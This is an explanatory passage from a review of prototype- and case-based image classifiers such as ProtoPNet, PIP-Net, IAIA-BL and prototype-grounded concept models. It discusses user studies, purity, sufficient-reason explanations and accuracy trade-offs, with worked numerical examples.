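Suppose one hospital uses KMEx prototypes to make its diagnoses, while another uses the original network and only displays the prototypes beside its diagnoses. Whenever the two systems give the same diagnosis, a doctor sees the same screen and will presumably make the same decision. If the screen helps her, it helps her equally in both hospitals, even though the prototypes determined the diagnosis in only one.

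Equal benefits would therefore suggest that looking at relevant images helps people, perhaps because they learn from them what a species or a disease looks like. That would be a good reason to display cases, but not to replace the black box, because it wouldn't support the claim that building cases into the model makes it more understandable.

The available evidence does not settle whether built-in neighbours help people as much as neighbours attached to a black box. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, people classified ImageNet images better with a black box's neighbours than with no explanation. Their own built-in neighbours did not help, but the two studies used different images and predictions.

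Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, attach prototypes to a trained network without changing its output. They recombine the numbers in its last feature map so that each channel responds to a more distinct feature, reverse the change in the final layer, and illustrate each channel with training images. They recruited 60 participants per dataset for each of two studies. In one, participants saw explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and chose the class that they thought the model had predicted. Guessing would be right half the time. The results for birds were:

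| Method | How the prototypes relate to the model | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Built in | 51.5% |
| EPIC | Attached | 55.0% |
| PIP-Net | Built in | 60.0% |
| InfoDisent | Built in | 64.7% |
| LucidPPN | Built in | 67.9% |

The attached prototypes did slightly better than ProtoPNet's and worse than those of the other three models. When participants instead judged whether a bird prediction was correct, those using EPIC accepted 61.1% of the correct predictions and 70.6% of the wrong ones, a worse result than HIVE found for ProtoPNet. Built-in prototypes did better in most of these comparisons, but at least some of the figures come from earlier studies with other participants, and the models differ in much more than whether their prototypes are built in. A fair test would compare built-in and attached prototypes using the same encoder, images and labels.

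An explanation can be faithful even if it doesn't help people predict or check the model. A complete list of ProtoPNet's weights and scores would describe its final calculation exactly, but would help almost nobody. Usefulness also depends on the reader's knowledge, the screen layout and how often the model is wrong, none of which affects whether the explanation matches the calculation.

An experiment could still reveal a benefit of building the cases into the model if it tested something that depends on their role in producing the label. For example, participants could predict the model's label after the nearest case is deleted, since the deletion can change the label only when the cases are built in. None of these studies included such a task.

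## Can the similarity itself be made understandable?

Participants in the experiments could follow the vote but often rejected the matches, so the similarity is the part that most needs explaining. A developer could try to explain it by applying a separate method to the trained encoder, but that would be post-hoc explanation, which case-based classifiers were supposed to make unnecessary. If she leaves the encoder alone, the critics' objection still applies.

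Researchers have tried several ways around this dilemma. Some accept post-hoc explanations, but only for individual similarity scores. Others train the encoder so that its similarity scores better match people's judgments, or tie each prototype to a named concept. Even if every explanation must stop somewhere, these methods could end it at something people can check.

### Measuring what a match depends on

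Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered bird photographs to find out what ProtoPNet's matches depended on. They changed five characteristics, one at a time. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or contrast, warped shapes with a wave, and smoothed away fine texture. For each change, they kept the compared cell fixed and calculated

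importance = original similarity score − score after the change

Suppose a patch with a red crown has a score of 4.6 for some prototype:

| Change to the photograph | New score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the hue | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Warp the shapes | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Smooth the texture | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Reduce the saturation | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Reduce the contrast | 4.5 | 0.1 |

A user can now say that the two patches are similar mainly in colour. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average the importance over all training photographs, giving more weight to those that match the prototype well. They do this because changing the hue of a photograph that doesn't contain the feature can't reveal how much the feature's colour counts. If one photograph scores 4 and loses 2 points when its hue changes, while another scores 0.5 and loses nothing, the plain average is 1.0 and the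 weighted average is 1.8.

Some of the results contradicted what people would guess from the pictures. One prototype showed red webbed feet, and hue mattered far more than shape. Another seemed to represent a red eye, but hue mattered little. Nauta and colleagues then looked at the highest-scoring photographs of other species. The first prototype matched red feet, and the second matched dark and light stripes around the eye. This is a useful check, because the importance scores had implied which new photographs would match. However, the researchers present only selected examples and note that no correct explanations exist for comparison.

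They also compared importance scores from the training and test photographs, and reported extremely small p-values as confirmation that the two sets did not differ. Such small p-values normally indicate a difference, so the report of this test probably contains an error.

Showing more patches can reveal some of the same information. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) modified prototype networks to illustrate each prototype with several training patches, and reported accuracy comparable to the original networks'. If the patches show different parts of different birds, all in the same shade of blue, a user can infer that the prototype represents the colour. But the patches can only rule out properties in which they differ. If every blue patch also shows a wing, the user still can't tell whether the wing matters.

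### Explaining a smaller function

Nauta and colleagues' method is post hoc, since a developer applies it to a finished model, and its explanations can be wrong. But like the saliency methods that locate patches, it only needs to explain individual similarity scores, because the vote explains the rest of the prediction.

This lets us calculate how much an error in the explanation could matter. Suppose an explanation predicted each similarity score to within 0.5. The red-bellied woodpecker led the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.85 points, and each species has ten prototypes. If all 20 weights are about 1.1 and the effect of other prototypes is negligible, the predicted lead could be wrong by at most 20 × 1.1 × 0.5 = 11 points, so the explanation would still correctly rank the red-bellied woodpecker above the red-cockaded.

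The five importance scores are not enough for this calculation, because they measure the effects of five particular changes and can't be used to predict the score of an arbitrary photograph. They can also miss features that interact. Suppose a prototype scores 4.6 if a patch has either a red crown or barred feathers, and 0.7 if it has neither. In a patch that has both, changing only the hue or only the texture would leave the score at 4.6, so both would have an importance of zero. Nauta and colleagues leave such interactions to future work, and note that smoothing the texture may also alter shapes slightly.

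The choice of characteristics limits the answer too. None of the five is file compression, which misled ProtoPNet in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

### Minimal sets of features

Another approach is to find a set of the input's features that is enough to fix the classifier's decision, so that any input with the same values for those features gets the same label. Barceló and colleagues study such sets, called sufficient reasons, for nearest-neighbour models.

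In a version of one of their examples, a classifier stores birds with all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features and copies the label of the nearest one. Birds belong to species A if they have a barred back and also a red crown or a short tail. A new bird has none of these features, so the classifier rejects species A. "No barred back" is a sufficient reason by itself. "No red crown and no short tail" is also a sufficient reason, but neither half is enough alone.

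With a single nearest neighbour and yes-or-no features, a developer can check a proposed set as follows:

1. Take a stored case that has a different label from the new input.
2. Keep the new input's values for the features in the set, and copy all the others from the stored case.
3. Classify the result.
4. Repeat for every stored case with a different label. If the new input's label never changes, the set is sufficient.

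The check becomes much harder when the features are yes-or-no and three or more neighbours vote, and no known method is efficient in every case. For Euclidean distance and a fixed number of neighbours, Barceló and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find a set from which nothing can be removed. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard.

Unlike Nauta and colleagues' measurements, these explanations come with a proof. But in a case-based classifier with an encoder, the features in the proof are the unnamed numbers in the embedding.

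Even the size of the smallest sufficient reason can depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose the latent space represents each input as two numbers, with a stored case of class A at (0, 0) and one of class B at (2, 0). The classifier assigns an input to class A whenever its first number is below 1, so that number alone is a sufficient reason. If the developer rotates the latent space by 45 degrees, every distance and label stays the same, but the boundary now runs diagonally, so a sufficient reason needs both numbers.

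She could instead look for sufficient sets of pixels. These would mean more to a user, but the proof would have to cover the encoder as well as the distance, and the efficient methods for nearest neighbours would no longer apply.

### Training on altered views of the same patch

Changing the encoder during training avoids having to explain an arbitrary similarity afterwards. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrate the problem in *PIP-Net* with cartoons of children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A model such as ProtoPNet could learn one prototype for both, because both predict the same class. The prototype would vote for the correct class, but people would see no similarity between the sun and the dog.

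PIP-Net's training gives the encoder a standard of similarity that doesn't come from the class labels. The developer makes two altered versions of each photograph, using changes that people would consider unimportant. At each cell, the model divides a total of 1 among its prototypes. Training then minimises the alignment loss, which is the average over all cells of

−log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the two versions' shares for the same cell. If the shares are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If both are (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.69. It reaches zero only when both versions assign the cell entirely to the same prototype.

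A model could achieve this by assigning every cell to the same prototype, so another term encourages every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of photographs. The developer trains the model on these two terms for ten rounds, then adds the class labels and continues training.

This answers part of the objection, because people's judgements about which changes are unimportant now influence the encoder. But the alignment loss only compares two versions of the same patch, so a single prototype for both a sun and a dog could still have zero loss, provided that the other prototypes appeared elsewhere. Training also only encourages the encoder to ignore the kinds of change that the developer includes, so an invisible difference that she didn't think of could still affect the match.

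### What purity measures

Since the training terms do not guarantee meaningful prototypes, Nauta and colleagues measured how consistent they were. Their photographs come with the positions of body parts, marked by people. For each prototype, they took the ten patches with the highest scores and counted how often the same body part appeared in them. If seven contain an eye and no other part appears more often, the prototype's purity is 0.7. The average purity on the training photographs was:

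| Model | Encoder | Before training on class labels | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | – | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | – | 0.35 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | – | 0.44 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.92 |

PIP-Net's prototypes were the most consistent, but much of the difference comes from the encoder. PIP-Net's purity is 0.19 higher than ProtoPNet's with a ResNet and 0.48 higher with a ConvNeXt. With a ResNet, training on altered views alone produced a purity of only 0.29, lower than ProtoPNet's. PIP-Net's high purity therefore applies to one trained combination of encoder, losses and data, and a developer who changes any of them has to measure it again.

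PIP-Net identified 84.3% of the birds correctly with the ConvNeXt encoder. The ordinary ConvNeXt networks in the earlier comparisons scored 84.2% and 88.4%, so using PIP-Net could reduce accuracy by anywhere from zero to about four percentage points. On a collection of 158 more varied classes, PIP-Net scored 85%, compared with 91% for a black-box model, but Nauta and colleagues had not fully tuned PIP-Net for that test.

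Purity shows whether a prototype keeps selecting the same part, but not what it responds to in that part. The prototype that seemed to represent a red eye but responded to the stripes around it would have the same purity under either description. Purity would also be the same if the prototype selected only eyes in compressed photographs. The measure is calculated from the positions of the patches, although a cell may depend on pixels elsewhere. And because it uses only the ten best matches, it leaves out eyes that the prototype fails to match. When Nauta and colleagues counted every patch with a score above 0.5 on the more varied collection, purity was still 92%, but that count also leaves out missed eyes.

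Purity can also be too strict a measure. Nauta and colleagues point out that a prototype that matches anything bright blue would make sense to people but would have low purity if it matched several body parts.

High purity may not help people much, since participants in Borycki and colleagues' study were not much better than chance at identifying PIP-Net's predictions for birds.

### Splitting mixed prototypes

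Users can repair some of the remaining mixtures themselves. *Personalized Interpretability* describes YoursProtoP, a method for splitting a PIP-Net prototype that represents two things, such as a head and a wing:

1. The user sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into two groups, or a program does it automatically.
2. The developer copies the part of the network that detects the prototype, so there are now two detectors.
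3. Further training makes one detector respond to the heads and the other to the wings. The rest of the encoder stays fixed.
4. A last round of training adjusts the two prototypes' vote weights.

In a test on birds, the program selected the ten prototypes with the clearest mixtures. Splitting them raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90, while the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But a PIP-Net bird model has about 495 prototypes, so an improvement of 0.06 in ten of them would raise the average purity for the whole model by roughly 0.001. Splitting many prototypes may also reduce accuracy, which fell as the number of splits increased on a set of artificial birds.

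The method was also tried by 54 online participants, 18 for each of three datasets:

| Photographs | Selected prototypes judged mixed | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between users on sorting patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The labelling took participants only six to ten minutes on average. But they judged the results of their own sorting, and no comparison group saw an ineffective split. They also did not have to predict what the model would do. The low agreement on cats and dogs suggests that one user's consistent prototype may look mixed to another.

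Because the encoder stays fixed, splitting can only separate things the encoder already represents differently. The automatic search has the same weakness because it looks for groups of patches whose embeddings are far apart. If the encoder gave heads and wings nearly identical embeddings, the search would probably miss the mixture, and the detectors would have little basis for telling heads from wings.

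### Marking the relevant region

Experts can influence the encoder earlier, by marking the parts of an image it should use. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) presents a case-based classifier for masses in mammograms. The classifier compares the edge of a mass with prototypes of clearly defined, fuzzy and spiky edges, then uses the scores for these types to predict whether the mass is malignant.

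Barnett and colleagues first tried ProtoPNet, which was accurate but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. They therefore asked a radiologist to mark the relevant edges in 30 images and added a penalty for matches elsewhere.

Suppose an image has four areas, and a prototype's similarity scores there are 3, 1, 0 and 2. The radiologist has marked the first two areas as relevant. If the prototype belongs to the correct type of edge, only the scores outside the marked areas count, and the penalty is √(0² + 2²) = 2. If it belongs to another type, it shouldn't match anywhere, so all the scores count and the penalty is √(3² + 1² + 0² + 2²) ≈ 3.7. For images without detailed markings, a rectangle around the mass serves as the relevant area.

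To test the result, Barnett and colleagues defined activation precision as the share of a prototype's most active 5% of pixels that fall inside the marked area. They report that their model's maps were more likely to highlight the mass, and less likely to highlight healthy tissue, than maps from two saliency methods applied to an ordinary network.

They observed no loss of accuracy compared with a black box. The model classified 83% of the edges correctly (95% confidence interval 75% to 92%), but with only 78 test images, a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed. They had also excluded two types of edge that accounted for 620 of the 1,136 original images, mostly because the edge was obscured.

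The markings identify the region the encoder should use, but not which features within it matter. A prototype could match two spiky edges because of scanner noise along those edges. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the model uses the marked region either, because it applies to the same kind of enlarged map that can misplace ProtoPNet's patches. The model could therefore use tissue outside the markings and still have a low penalty, and activation precision would not detect this because it relies on such maps too.

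### Prototypes tied to named concepts

The mammography model names the three types of edge but not the features that its prototypes detect. A concept bottleneck model names the features. It first predicts concepts that are labeled in the training data, such as "brown hair" or "red wing", and then predicts the class from them. But a black-box network predicts the concepts, so its prediction of "brown hair" might depend on the background.

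Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, add prototypes to this design. Their model works as follows:

1. A separate network cuts the image into parts, such as hair and lips, and blacks out everything else around each part.
2. An encoder compares each part with every prototype and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1.
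3. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts. The model averages the prototypes' concepts, weighted by their shares, and decides whether each concept is present.
4. Another network predicts the class from the concepts.

A user can check the table of pictures and concepts to see whether the pictures labelled "brown hair" show brown hair. If those pictures include several hairstyles, the user can infer that style probably doesn't matter.

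The model computes each prototype's embedding by running its picture through the encoder, so the embedding can contain only information from that picture. Halfway through training, the model replaces the prototypes' pictures with real parts of training images. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, a prototype's embedding can depend on pixels outside the patch the user sees.

This is a real improvement, and it comes from the architecture rather than from a measurement on one dataset. But a picture can contain information that people can't see, such as compression artifacts, and the encoder still determines how similar a new part is to the picture. Colamonaco and colleagues define "red" as looking like one of the pictures labelled red, and "looking like" means having a similar embedding. An additional training term favors prototypes whose pixels are close to the input's, but doesn't guarantee that the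 model selects them.

Showing only the most similar prototype can also mislead. Suppose a patch of hair has a share of 0.40 for a black-haired prototype and shares of 0.35 and 0.25 for two brown-haired ones. The brown-haired prototypes total 0.60, so the model predicts brown hair even though the closest prototype has black hair.

The cost in accuracy was small compared with an ordinary concept bottleneck model:

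| Task | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Attributes of faces | 84.7% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Bird species | 64.5% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

For faces, accuracy at predicting the concepts fell from 81.3% to 78.5%. The bird result is only weak evidence about visual prototypes, because Colamonaco and colleagues trained all the models on another network's embeddings, not on photographs. They treated each bird as a single part, so the guarantee for birds applies to a list of numbers rather than a picture. In these experiments, the last step from concepts to class was also a neural network, which is harder to follow than ProtoPNet's weighted sum.

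The table of concepts helped correct errors. Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the 3s and 4s in the training set of digit images, which gave some prototypes the wrong concept. Correcting those prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%, and removing them raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%. The mistakes were easy to spot because anyone can see that a picture of a 3 should not have the label "1". A prototype with the right label but a flaw that people can't see would be much harder to find.

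The main drawback is that developers need labels for every concept, though other AI models can sometimes supply them. Developers also need a way to divide images into parts, and they have to choose how many prototypes to use. A larger table tends to improve accuracy but takes longer to inspect. Colamonaco and colleagues used 120 prototypes for faces. They show example rows in which the concepts are easy to recognise, but they did not test whether people could use the table to predict which concepts the model would find in a new image.
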